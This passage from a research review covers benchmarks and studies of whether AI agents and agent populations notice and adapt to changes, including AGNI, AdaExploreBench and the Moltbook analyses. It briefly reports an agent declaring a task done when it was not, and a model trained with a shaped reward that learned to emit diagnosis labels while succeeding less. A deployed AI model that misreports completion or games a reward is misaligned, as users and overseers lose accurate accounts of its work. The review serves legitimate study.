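Other results make reluctance to cheat an unlikely main cause. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning never mentioned the solution in 97% of gpt-oss-120b's cases and 98.5% of GLM-4.7's. Stronger evidence comes from renaming the file to README.md, a name that gives an agent worried about cheating no reason to avoid it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened or used the file in 37.5% of attempts under that name, against 37.1% when it was called solution.sh. Interaction rose to 53% when the harness responded to a discovery by asking the agent to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant, which hints at the file without giving permission to use it. The paper doesn't rule out reluctance to cheat, though, and it may explain some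 of the cases where gpt-oss-120b mentioned the file and moved on.

These tasks test whether an agent uses information it was not looking for, as it would need to use a notice about the bridge. The solution is there from the start, so nothing changes during the tasks.

### Whether the agent works out what changed

Diagnosing a change is easy when the possible changes are few and every action brings feedback, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test from psychology. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and learns after each match whether it was correct. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without notice.

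Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave 64 rounds of this test to 120 people and five models. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than the people did, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people. The researchers told both the people and the models that the rule could change, which removes part of the difficulty.

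All the models except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors (continuing with the old rule after a change) than other errors, while people showed the reverse. The models' pattern is consistent with quick adaptation and need not indicate inertia, because a perfect player would show it too. The first match after an unannounced change must follow the old rule, which makes one perseverative error. The player then has two rules left to try and picks the wrong one half the time, which adds half an error of the other kind on average. People's extra errors of that kind came from something other than this search for the new rule.

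*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) made diagnosis much harder. In each of 256 episodes, the agent has a job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. It sees cases described by several numbers and picks one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule decides which action earns the highest reward. In a factory, for instance, the right action might be to stop a machine only when its temperature and vibration are both high. Partway through the episode, the rule changes without notice. One number that mattered is replaced by another, and the effect of a third reverses.

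The agent can investigate by making up test cases, called probes, and seeing what each action would earn, and it decides how many to run. The harness deletes past evaluation cases and the agent's choices from the context, leaving only the payoffs and the agent's own probes. Wang and colleagues did this so that an agent could not learn the rule just by rereading old cases.

They asked each agent which numbers mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. The differences between its two answers are the changes it has recognised. Change recognition compares this set with the true one by the F1 score:

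F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where precision P is the share of reported changes that are real and recall R is the share of real changes that the agent reports. An agent that reports two of three real changes and nothing false has P = 1, R = 0.67 and F1 = 0.8. Calibrated accuracy measures how well the chosen actions paid, with 0 for random choice and 100 for the best choice every time.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition (%) | Old probes repeated later, per episode |
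|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 10.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 16.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 10.3 |

The strongest model recognised changes ten times as well as the weakest. In the six models that had learned something before the change, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points immediately afterwards. By the last two batches of cases, these models had only partly recovered and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier accuracy.

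In 36.3% of eligible episodes, the agent gave exactly the same assessment before and after the change. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. The agents couldn't have copied their first assessment, because the harness had removed it from the context. But the harness left in probes from before the change without marking them as out of date.

Some of these identical assessments may be failures at the first step. An agent that sees its payoffs fall but runs no new probes has little evidence for a diagnosis, and GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one of its old probes per episode. Within a model, agents tended to recognise change better in episodes where they repeated more probes (a correlation of 0.37). But when the harness forced agents to probe more, average accuracy fell by 2 points, so which probes an agent runs seems to matter more than how many.

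Leaving the past cases in the context raised average accuracy by 9.4 points, more than the 6.2 points gained by removing the rule change. The town's shops also usually keep a record of earlier days, so the default scores, which come from agents whose past cases were masked, probably make diagnosis look harder than it would be there. However, Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the old cases in view, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on stale evidence.

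Agents were also better at noticing that a new number mattered than that an old one had reversed. A reversal requires an agent to give up something it had correctly learned. Agents caught the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and did the opposite in 4.1%.

### Whether the agent revises its plan

Singh and colleagues built their tests with a pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). GPT-5.5 first solves a command-line task several times, and a model lists the assumptions behind those solutions, such as permission to write to a certain folder. The pipeline then breaks one assumption but leaves the instructions and grading unchanged. It keeps the new version of the task only if the old solution fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 solves it at least once.

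If P is the share of attempts that succeed, then

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel,
disclosure gain = P_disclosed − P_novel,
recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

The base task is the original, the novel task breaks an assumption of the original, and the disclosed task is the novel task with a sentence added to the instructions that states what changed but not what to do about it. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on the base task, 60% on the novel task and 81% on the disclosed task has a gap of 30 percentage points, a gain of 21 points and a recovery fraction of 21/30, or 0.7.

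Averaged over seven models, success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the easiest set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the hardest. A model that often fails the original tasks has fewer successes to lose, so the smaller drop in percentage points on harder tasks does not mean that agents adapt better to them. As a share of the original success rate, the losses are 37%, 41% and 29%, from easiest to hardest.

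The table gives the results for the easiest set. A retry here means repeating a failed approach or a superficial variant of it.

| Model | Base (%) | Novel (%) | Gap | Attempts with a retry (%) | Chance that a retry follows a retry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 10 |
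| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 15.2 | 50 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 27.8 | 40 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 28.1 | 35 |

An agent's performance on the original task does not reliably predict how well it adapts. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the base tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the novel ones. GPT-5.5's scores are slightly inflated because the pipeline discarded every task that GPT-5.5 could not solve.

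Stating the change in the instructions closed 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore comes from having to find out what has changed, and the rest from dealing with it. The split is approximate, because an agent that knows about the change from the start can plan around it and never has to abandon a plan.

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn by the stage the agent had reached, to see where attempts fail. As agents, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts, respectively. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% and successfully revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

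Singh and colleagues emphasise this difference after recognition, which explains why one model adapts so much better than the other. But even GPT-5.5 failed 25.5% of the time and did not recognise the change in 19.4% of attempts, so most of its remaining failures come from not recognising the change. The labels depend on what agents write down, so an agent that adapts without mentioning the change may be counted as not recognising it.

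Strategy revisions also succeeded more often when they followed a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 96% of cases when it revised after a diagnosis and 68% when it revised without one. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, since harder tasks may make both diagnosis and success less likely.

The agents in these tests never saw the original environment, so they had no record of past successes for induction heads to copy. Their wrong assumptions must have come from training or from the first few steps of the attempt. Once an agent has repeated a failed command, though, its context contains a pattern to continue, and the four weakest adapters followed one retry with another at least 35% of the time.

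*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks in which the environment changes partway through. Prices might shift while an agent is buying the cheapest flight, or a road might close while it is planning a delivery. Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts and found what they call stale-state execution, in which the agent keeps calling the same tools with nearly the same inputs after the environment has changed. In one case, an agent kept retrying a route after it was blocked. They call this failure dominant but give an example rather than a count.

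The best model, Claude 4.6 Opus, completed 35.4% of the 227 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 32.2%, GPT-5.4-mini 12.9% and Llama-3.1-8B 5.1%. These scores reflect more than missed changes, since some tasks would be hard even if nothing changed. Hui and colleagues therefore removed the changes and tested four models again. All four did better, and their ranking changed considerably, much as it did in AGNI.

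### Whether the agent acts on the change

An agent can identify a problem and still finish with the wrong result. In another AGNI task, the agent had to restore lost edits to a website, including a new biography. The researchers had set Git, a program that tracks versions of files, to reuse an old decision and keep the old biography. In two runs, Kimi-2.6 recognised that Git had reused the decision and left the old text in place. It fetched the new biography in one run, but in the other it accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved and declared the job done.

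Hui and colleagues found the same kind of failure, in which an agent reassigns some resources and stops without checking whether they meet the demand. The baker makes this mistake if he orders one sack of flour by boat and doesn't check whether it is enough.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, examined whether agents drop a routine once it stops working. The agents had three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at any time. The working group changed without notice during a 90-turn session. After a shared beginning, each session split into copies in which the working group either changed or stayed the same. The unchanged copies provide the kind of comparison the bridge example needs.

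Ye's main measure, set-shifting accuracy, is the share of tool calls that go to the working group, multiplied across the periods after each possible change. For example, shares of 0.8 and 0.5 give an accuracy of 0.4. The first three columns below cover the first time a switch to a group that had never been reliable followed an earlier switch, except the fixed-routine figure, which covers all periods.

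| Model | Calls to the working group (%) | Turns completed (%) | Periods with one fixed routine (%) | Average accuracy, without and with a policy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 17 | 60 | 66 | 0.13, 0.15 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 40 | 66 | 50 | 0.38, 0.74 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 23 | 39 | 66 | 0.25, 0.32 |
| gpt-5.5 | 25 | 87 | 9 | 0.14, 0.86 |

GPT-5.5 scored poorly on accuracy but completed the most turns, because it often called several groups in the same turn and one of them usually worked. In the town, this would be a baker who orders flour by cart and by boat every morning. The flour arrives whether or not the baker has read the notice, but many orders are wasted. GPT-5.5 would seem to have adapted if judged only by task success, and to have failed if judged only by accuracy.

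The policy prompt told agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek followed it well, which suggests they could already read the feedback but did not adopt this strategy on their own. The other two models hardly improved.

Feedback can also have too much influence. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people and two small models that are now old choose between two options 100 times, and showed them the results of both options after each choice. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and took away 10 points otherwise.

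After the rare loss, people became more likely to switch, whichever option they had just chosen. Those who had chosen B switched away from it 33% of the time, up from 22% after an ordinary gain. Those who had chosen A switched to B 58% of the time, up from 48%, even though B had just done badly. A surprise seems to make people reconsider even a choice that turned out well.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not show this effect. On average, they chose whichever option had paid more in the last round 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and how it received its history, compared with 67% for people. After a large loss from B, the models avoided it for one round and then went back to it, which is recency rather than inertia.

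The payoffs stayed the same throughout, so neither habit counts as a correct response to a change. In the two-armed bandits, by contrast, models rarely left an option after a loss. The feedback may explain the difference, because models in the bandit tasks saw only what their own choice had earned and had no evidence that the other option was doing better.

### Training agents to adapt

General training on command-line tasks can widen the gap between an agent's success on base tasks and on novel ones. Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on base tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on novel ones, so the gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points.

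Replacing half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half worked much better, raising novel success to 29.5%, with base success at 59.8%. When the model also had to label each action during training as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, novel success reached 37.9% and base success 64.3%. Since AGNI produced both the training changes and the test changes, some of the gain may come from the model learning what AGNI's changes are like. On a second set of tasks, which were very hard for this small model, the altered training tasks raised novel success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

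Rewarding the signs of adaptation worked less well. With one reward for trying new fixes after a diagnosis, the model followed up 88.2% of failures with a diagnosis or revision, up from 31.5%. Its success on novel tasks, however, fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The model had learned to produce the labels and try more fixes, but more of its commands failed.

Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of supervised fine-tuning, including one in which files disappeared and came back during the task, but none raised the rate at which agents used the planted solutions. Hui and colleagues had more success with supervised fine-tuning on tasks that change midway, which raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on their benchmark from 10.6% to 23.1%. Removing blind retries and similar mistakes from the training examples added only 2 more points, but cut the average number of tool calls from 32.7 to 15.3.

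### Whether low diversity goes with missed changes

Of these studies, only the one by Engländer and colleagues directly connects a failure to use new information with a narrower range of solutions. They fine-tuned one model on AppWorld tasks alone and another on a broader range of command-line tasks, with three training runs each. On AppWorld tasks with planted solutions, the narrowly trained model used the solution in at least one of ten attempts on 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the broadly trained model. Every broadly trained run scored higher than every narrowly trained one.

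The evidence on diversity is weaker. Engländer and colleagues measured it by how much success improves with extra attempts, since ten attempts that all take the same approach succeed or fail together. On the original AppWorld tasks, the narrow model succeeded more often with one attempt (43.8% against 34.7%) but slightly less often with ten (62.0% against 64.3%), and the ten-attempt ranges across three runs overlap. A model also gains less from extra attempts if it solves the same tasks more reliably, even if its approaches are as varied as before.

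On Terminal-Bench, the narrow model used the planted solution in 40.8% of attempts and the broad one in 50.3%. The gap arose almost entirely because the narrow model found the solution less often; once they had found it, both models used it about 63% of the time. Engländer and colleagues did not test the model before fine-tuning, so the results show that the narrow model did worse than the broad one, but not whether narrow training made the model worse than it was originally.

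In the temperature test, more random sampling should have made the agent's attempts more varied, but it did not make the agent any more likely to use what it found. This is evidence against a simple link between how varied an agent's attempts are and whether it uses its discoveries.

Ye's results are mixed on whether varied behaviour goes with responding to change. GPT-5.5 had the most varied routines and completed the most turns after the switch described above, but it was also the most capable of the four models. DeepSeek's sessions differed greatly from one another because some settled early on a group that later worked and others on one that did not, and many then kept to their choice whatever happened. A set of such sessions would look diverse even though each agent in it failed to respond to the change.

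The other studies did not measure the diversity of the agents' outputs alongside their response to change. Hui and colleagues come closest. They found that success rose substantially when models had eight attempts at a task instead of one. However, the best model still stayed below 50%, and extra attempts help with any task where the outcome depends partly on chance.

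## How populations respond to new events

A town can cope with a closed bridge even if most of its shopkeepers miss the notice, as long as one of them reads it and tells the others, who then act on it. Having more shopkeepers helps less if they all tend to miss the same things.

### The chance that at least one agent notices

Suppose each of 100 agents notices an event with probability 0.1. If they notice independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so at least one almost surely notices. If they are perfectly correlated, they all notice or all miss it, so the chance that at least one notices is 0.1, the same as for a single agent. If they are perfectly correlated half the time and independent otherwise, the chance that at least one notices is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.99997 ≈ 0.55.

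More generally, let c be the probability that a shared draw decides, which is also the correlation between any two agents. With n agents that each notice with probability p,

P(at least one notices) = cp + (1 − c)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

| Agents (p = 0.1) | Independent (c = 0) | Half shared (c = 0.5) | Perfectly correlated (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
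| 100 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

When half the draws are shared, increasing the population from 100 agents to 1,000 has almost no effect on the chance that at least one agent notices the event. On average, ten out of 100 agents notice it in every column, but when agents are perfectly correlated, all of them notice it on one occasion in ten and none do otherwise.

The average correlation alone doesn't determine the chance that anyone notices an event. Suppose the 100 agents form ten independent groups of ten copies, and copies always behave alike. Most pairs come from different groups, so the average correlation is only 0.09, and the formula would put the chance that anyone notices at 0.92. The true chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Researchers therefore have to count directly how often every agent misses an event.

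An agent that notices a change helps the others only if they act on its report. If the twenty shops never talk and each has an independent 10% chance of reading the notice, at least one reads it 88% of the time, but on average only two order by boat.

Acting on every report would not work either, because agents also make false reports. If each of 100 independent agents wrongly reports an event on 1% of days, at least one agent does so on 63% of days. Acting only when five or more agents report an event would catch 98% of real events and lead to false alarms on about 0.3% of days. No such threshold helps when agents are perfectly correlated, because either all 100 report an event or none do.

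Agents do adopt information from one another. For example, biased scores persisted in hiring panels, and cheating spread between programmers. But the information in these cases was bad, and a town needs its shops to adopt good information.

### Varied posts, little sign of adaptation

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, has a much larger population in which to look for uptake. Its agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) covers 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments, from the launch in late January to 8 February 2026.

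The posts stayed varied. After the first few days, the average embedding of one day's posts was almost identical to the next day's, but individual posts remained far apart. Posts drew closer to their ten nearest neighbours for about three days and then stopped.

Some of the variety probably came from people. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found 106,916 owner accounts linked to agents, nearly all with one agent each, so the agents could have had very different instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) warns that apparent communities of agents may partly reflect people coordinating them.

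Li and colleagues then ran three tests of whether individual agents changed.

In their first test, Li and colleagues measured semantic drift. For each agent with at least ten posts, they averaged the embeddings of the earlier half of its posts and those of the later half separately, then took the cosine distance between the two averages. Drift was modest, went in no common direction and did not bring agents closer to the average of the whole network. The most active agents drifted least, which Li and colleagues interpreted as greater inertia.

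That last result could be an effect of averaging. Suppose an agent's posts have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another and its subject never changes. Two averages of five posts would be about 0.32 apart, because a few unusual posts can shift an average of five. Two averages of 50 posts would be about 0.04 apart. Active agents would therefore seem to drift less even if no agent's subject changed. The test had no baseline to correct for this.

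The second test, called Net Progress, concerned votes. Li and colleagues cut each agent's history into windows of, for example, ten posts, and found the centre of the best-scoring 30% and of the worst-scoring 30%. They then measured whether the next window moved towards the best posts and away from the worst:

NP = [d(next, worst) − d(now, worst)] − [d(next, best) − d(now, best)],

where d is cosine distance and "now" and "next" are the centres of the two windows. If an agent's distance from its worst posts grows from 0.30 to 0.33 and its distance from its best posts shrinks from 0.30 to 0.25, NP is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08.

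The baseline was NP recalculated after shuffling the scores among the posts in each window. The real values clustered around zero and nearly matched the shuffled ones. Calculating NP from runs of words instead of embeddings gave the same result.

The baseline makes this a much better test than the first, but many posts may have had no votes for agents to learn from. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, over a longer period that ended on 9 March. If six of an agent's ten posts have a score of zero, the "worst" three are chosen arbitrarily from those six, which brings the real result closer to the shuffled one.

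In the third test, Li and colleagues compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. They took, for example, the 20 posts on either side of the comment and measured their average similarity to the post the agent had commented on. As a baseline, they did the same with random posts from the same day. After the comment, the similarity was as likely to fall as to rise, and the results largely overlapped with the baseline.

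An agent needs forty posts to fill both windows, but the average author in the data had written between seven and eight, so this test mostly describes unusually prolific authors. The test is also demanding, because an agent can respond to a post without changing what it writes about afterwards. For example, a baker might comment on a bookseller's post but not mention books in her next twenty posts.

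Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking other agents to name influential users or notable posts. Thirty received no comments, and only one received valid references. They conclude that the agents lack a shared memory of which users are influential. But about 60% of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data also received no comments, so the lack of replies may have had little to do with the question.

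### Whether the feedback ever reached the agents

Li and colleagues describe their agents as having "profound individual inertia", meaning that votes and interaction do not change what the agents post. This is a failure to respond only if the votes entered the agents' contexts, and they may not have.

Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that wakes each agent at intervals to work through a task list. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the original set-up instructions, which told agents to fetch a file from Moltbook's website every four hours or more and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies of these files that the interval changed to 30 minutes on 5 February. The checklist told agents to look at the feed and perhaps write a comment or a post. It had no step for checking replies to their own posts until about 1 March, three weeks after Li and colleagues'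 data end.

An agent that only followed the checklist might never have learned how its posts were received. It is also unclear what agents remembered between visits. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as having no persistent memory across sessions, whereas Li and colleagues list agent-level memory among the platform's features. The instructions that Willison quotes had agents store the time of their last visit, but a timestamp does not record votes.

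The vote test therefore shows that the population did not adapt, but not how its agents would respond to feedback they could see. The comment test is a little more informative, because an agent presumably had the post in its context when it commented, though it may no longer have had it there when it wrote its next twenty posts.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach the opposite conclusion using much of the same platform's history. They split each agent's posts at the one with the most upvotes. Among the agents with the highest karma (a running total of votes), about 60% of posts came after the split, and they infer that success made these agents post more. They also find that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their own persona after the split, and that average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

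Neither result was compared with a baseline like the shuffled votes. If the top post were placed at random, nearly half of an agent's posts would come after the split, and the share was only about 35% for agents in the middle of the karma ranking. Agents were also drifting from their personas day by day, regardless of votes. Requests to mint a digital token in a fixed format made up 57.2% of the posts, so an agent that started minting would move away from its persona for a reason unrelated to upvotes. The evidence for no adaptation is stronger than the evidence for adaptation, even though it is uncertain what reached the agents.

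Changes to the instruction files come closer to a test with the event in context, since agents fetched the checklist on every visit.

| Date (2026) | Change to the instructions | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts per day there: 24,055 to 4,167 |
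| About 1 March | Don't post just because time has passed | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |
| About 1 March | Reply first to activity on your own posts | Threads in which the author takes part: 13.1% to 12.7% |
| About 1 March | Upvote whatever you enjoy | Comments with an upvote: 4.4% to 4.8% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits and explicit steps in the checklist change behaviour immediately, whereas general advice does not. The table only partly supports this. A limit that the platform enforces would reduce activity whether or not agents read about it. The step about replies had no visible effect, although the data cover only four days after the change.

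Most of the fall in posts prohibited by the cryptocurrency rule would probably have happened anyway, because other posts in the same community fell almost as much. The prohibited posts fell by 83%. They made up 40.5% of the community's posts before the rule and 35.7% afterwards, which implies that other posts fell by 79%, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day. The halving of posts in March may be better evidence, but daily volume had swung by more than that before, and there is no comparison group.

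### Comments that have little to do with the post

Comments avoid some of this uncertainty because the relevant information is in the post directly above. Shekkizhar and Earle found that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post, which is therefore more troubling than the lack of response to votes. Most of the agents they studied varied their comments, so here too the population looked diverse but was often unresponsive.

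The 65% figure is based on vocabulary alone. In the sample of about 50,000 comments, 56% shared no content words with their post, but embeddings showed that 29% of those were related to it in meaning. By both measures, about 40% of comments had no detectable connection to their post. The language-model judge's results also make the platform look somewhat worse than it is, because three quarters of the comments assessed came from those with no distinguishing vocabulary. Among comments with high overlap, the judge classed 62% as substantive or on topic.

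Later comments added less that was new. In threads with at least five comments, 32% of the words in the 15th comment were new to the thread, compared with 10% in the 30th. Some decline is inevitable because common words soon run out in any discussion, and Shekkizhar and Earle had no human threads for comparison. Still, the result suggests that adding more agents like these to a population would do little to help it notice changes the others had missed.

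Agents engaged more when they answered each other directly. Replies to other comments shared about four times as much vocabulary with the text they answered as comments on posts did, but they made up only 5% of the total. The overlap may be higher simply because better agents write the replies.

Some accounts may not have been language-model agents. In Li and colleagues' data, two accounts wrote 18% of comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found an account whose median interval between actions was 0.012 seconds, too short for a language model to read a post and write a reply. The two studies that report unresponsive agents also overlap, since one of the three collections that Shekkizhar and Earle combined has exactly as many posts and comments as Li and colleagues' full data. They are better read as two analyses of one platform than as independent confirmation.

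### Similar agents that all react at once

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. In each simulation, agents running the same model traded alongside noise traders, which bought and sold at random. The agents saw the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value. Each round, the price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales.

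The price followed the true value more closely as the share of language-model agents among the traders rose. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The order matches how heavily each model traded on a gap of a given size, with Gemini trading most. These uniform populations responded to both jumps, and their agreement helped because what they agreed on was true.

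Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of commentary to every agent's context in every round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. The average gap rose to between five and seven times its level with noise traders alone. Every trade had pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was neutral, but with the false commentary only 68% of trades did so for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

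An agent that followed the commentary would have aimed for a price of around 90 when the asset was worth 120, so large errors were to be expected. The agents did respond in this experiment, but to the wrong evidence. Adding more agents made the results worse because each new one read the same commentary and made the same mistake.

The mathematics resembles the detection example. Ross and colleagues split each trade into a part proportional to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between agents, the variance of their average over N agents is

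(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, while the second, which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor, stays the same. They estimated the floor by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. The variance for one model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. Averaging over 20 agents would reduce the variance to about 0.0106, compared with 0.001 if the agents were independent.

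In the same experiment, pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, much as more accurate models agree more often on their errors. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 48% to 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, though coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself.

This result is tentative, partly because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and are therefore far from independent. A weaker model may also answer more erratically, which would lower its correlation with every other model even if they shared the same leanings. Finally, the remainder is not necessarily error, because two models that both react sensibly to a recent price trend will have correlated remainders.

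The title's claim that better models can create riskier systems combines two separate findings. The scenarios showed a link between capability and correlation, and the market simulations showed a link between shared false information and bad prices. But every simulated market used copies of a single model, so no experiment tested whether a mixed group of capable models does more damage than a mixed group of weaker ones.

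Copies of one model can fail together without acting identically. In the asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), agents running the same model made varied price predictions but still converged to some extent on a flawed strategy during bubbles. Averaging across the agents would remove the individual variation in their errors but leave the part they shared.

### Reading the same documents

The false commentary reached every trader. Song (2026), in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, varied how many of the retrieved documents agents shared. The agents traded cryptocurrencies using historical minute-by-minute prices. They all saw the same market data, followed the same cautious risk limits and exchanged no messages. The harness also retrieved documents for each agent, and as the shared proportion rose from none to all, the average correlation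 between agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. Their combined positions became more volatile, and their profits did not systematically improve.

Agents that read the same material can therefore act alike without communicating. The experiment used historical prices, which the agents' trades could not move, so it shows herding but not how herding would affect a live market.

Both Song's results and the market simulation suggest a trade-off for the town. One notice in the square reaches every shop, but if it names the wrong bridge, every shop makes the same mistake. Giving the shops different sources protects against this, though fewer of them may hear about any particular event.

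### A test of responsiveness

None of these studies measures both how diverse a population is and how well it responds to a real change that its agents can see. The test proposed below draws on their designs and on the single-agent experiments. The percentages are invented to show how to read the results.

The researcher saves the complete state of the town on the evening of day 9, including every shop's memory, and starts all runs from that point. Each condition has 50 runs, which produce 1,000 shop plans for day 11. Each plan includes a choice from a fixed menu, so the researcher can count the plans that no longer rely on the cart without having to interpret their wording.

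| Condition | What happens on day 10 | Plans for day 11 that don't rely on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| No event | Nothing | 5% |
| No event, repeated | Nothing | 6% |
| Irrelevant event | A notice says that the town clock is under repair | 6% |
| Event | The bridge closes and a notice goes up | 17% |
| Announced event | The bridge closes, and every shop's prompt states this | 80% |

The runs with and without the event differ by 12 percentage points, while repeated runs without an event vary by about one point by chance. The repeats are needed because random sampling makes two runs differ even from the same starting point, and messages between shops can amplify small early differences. The irrelevant event tests whether shops change their plans in reaction to any new notice, and in this example they don't.

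The announced event separates shops that don't know about the closure from shops that can't deal with it. Four in five shops can find an alternative when told plainly about the closure, so the low figure of 17% mostly reflects a failure to find out about it or to work out what the notice means.

The harness logs the full context of every plan to separate these two failures. Suppose the notice appeared in the context of 30% of the plans in the event runs, and that 45% of those plans dropped the cart, compared with 5% of the rest. The overall share of plans that dropped the cart would then be 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 17%. If every shop had the notice in context and reacted at the same rate, that share would rise to 45%. The remaining gap, from 45% to 80%, would be due to shops that read the notice without drawing the right conclusion. The split is approximate because shops that check the square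 may also be more inclined to adapt.

The same runs show whether shops succeed and fail together. If n shops each adapt with probability p and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the number that adapt in a run is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 20 shops that each have a 0.17 probability of adapting, the variance in the number that adapt is 2.8 if they choose independently and 56 if they always all make the same choice. An observed variance of 8.2 would mean a correlation of 0.1 between shops. The researcher should also count the runs in which no shop adapted, since the correlation does not determine that number.

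Measuring uptake requires one more condition, in which only the baker sees the notice. If the shops can exchange messages in only half of these runs, comparing how many order by boat on day 12 with and without messaging shows how far her report spread. A version with a false notice would show whether the shops accept her mistakes just as readily.

Finally, the researcher has to vary how similar the shops are and repeat the whole test to find out whether similarity causes missed events. The town could run on one model or several, or the shops could draft their plans before or after reading one another's. The researcher should measure diversity before day 10, because a good response can make the shops more alike, as when they all order by boat. Mixing models also changes the shops' average capability, so each model needs its own single-model town for comparison. If the mixed town responds better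 than the average of those towns, its diversity is the likely reason.

### Changing roles when an event occurs

A population can also keep its members similar until something happens and only then assign them different roles. Büchi and colleagues built this into teams of simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning. For example, if one drone in a search team loses power, the others have to cover more ground.

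All the robots share one basic policy. When a detector registers an event, a second network takes the robots' observations and the type of event as input and produces a small adjustment to the shared policy for each robot. The adjustments stay fixed until the next event. The system scales them to keep the variety of behaviour at a chosen level, so the robots neither converge on one behaviour nor change roles at random.

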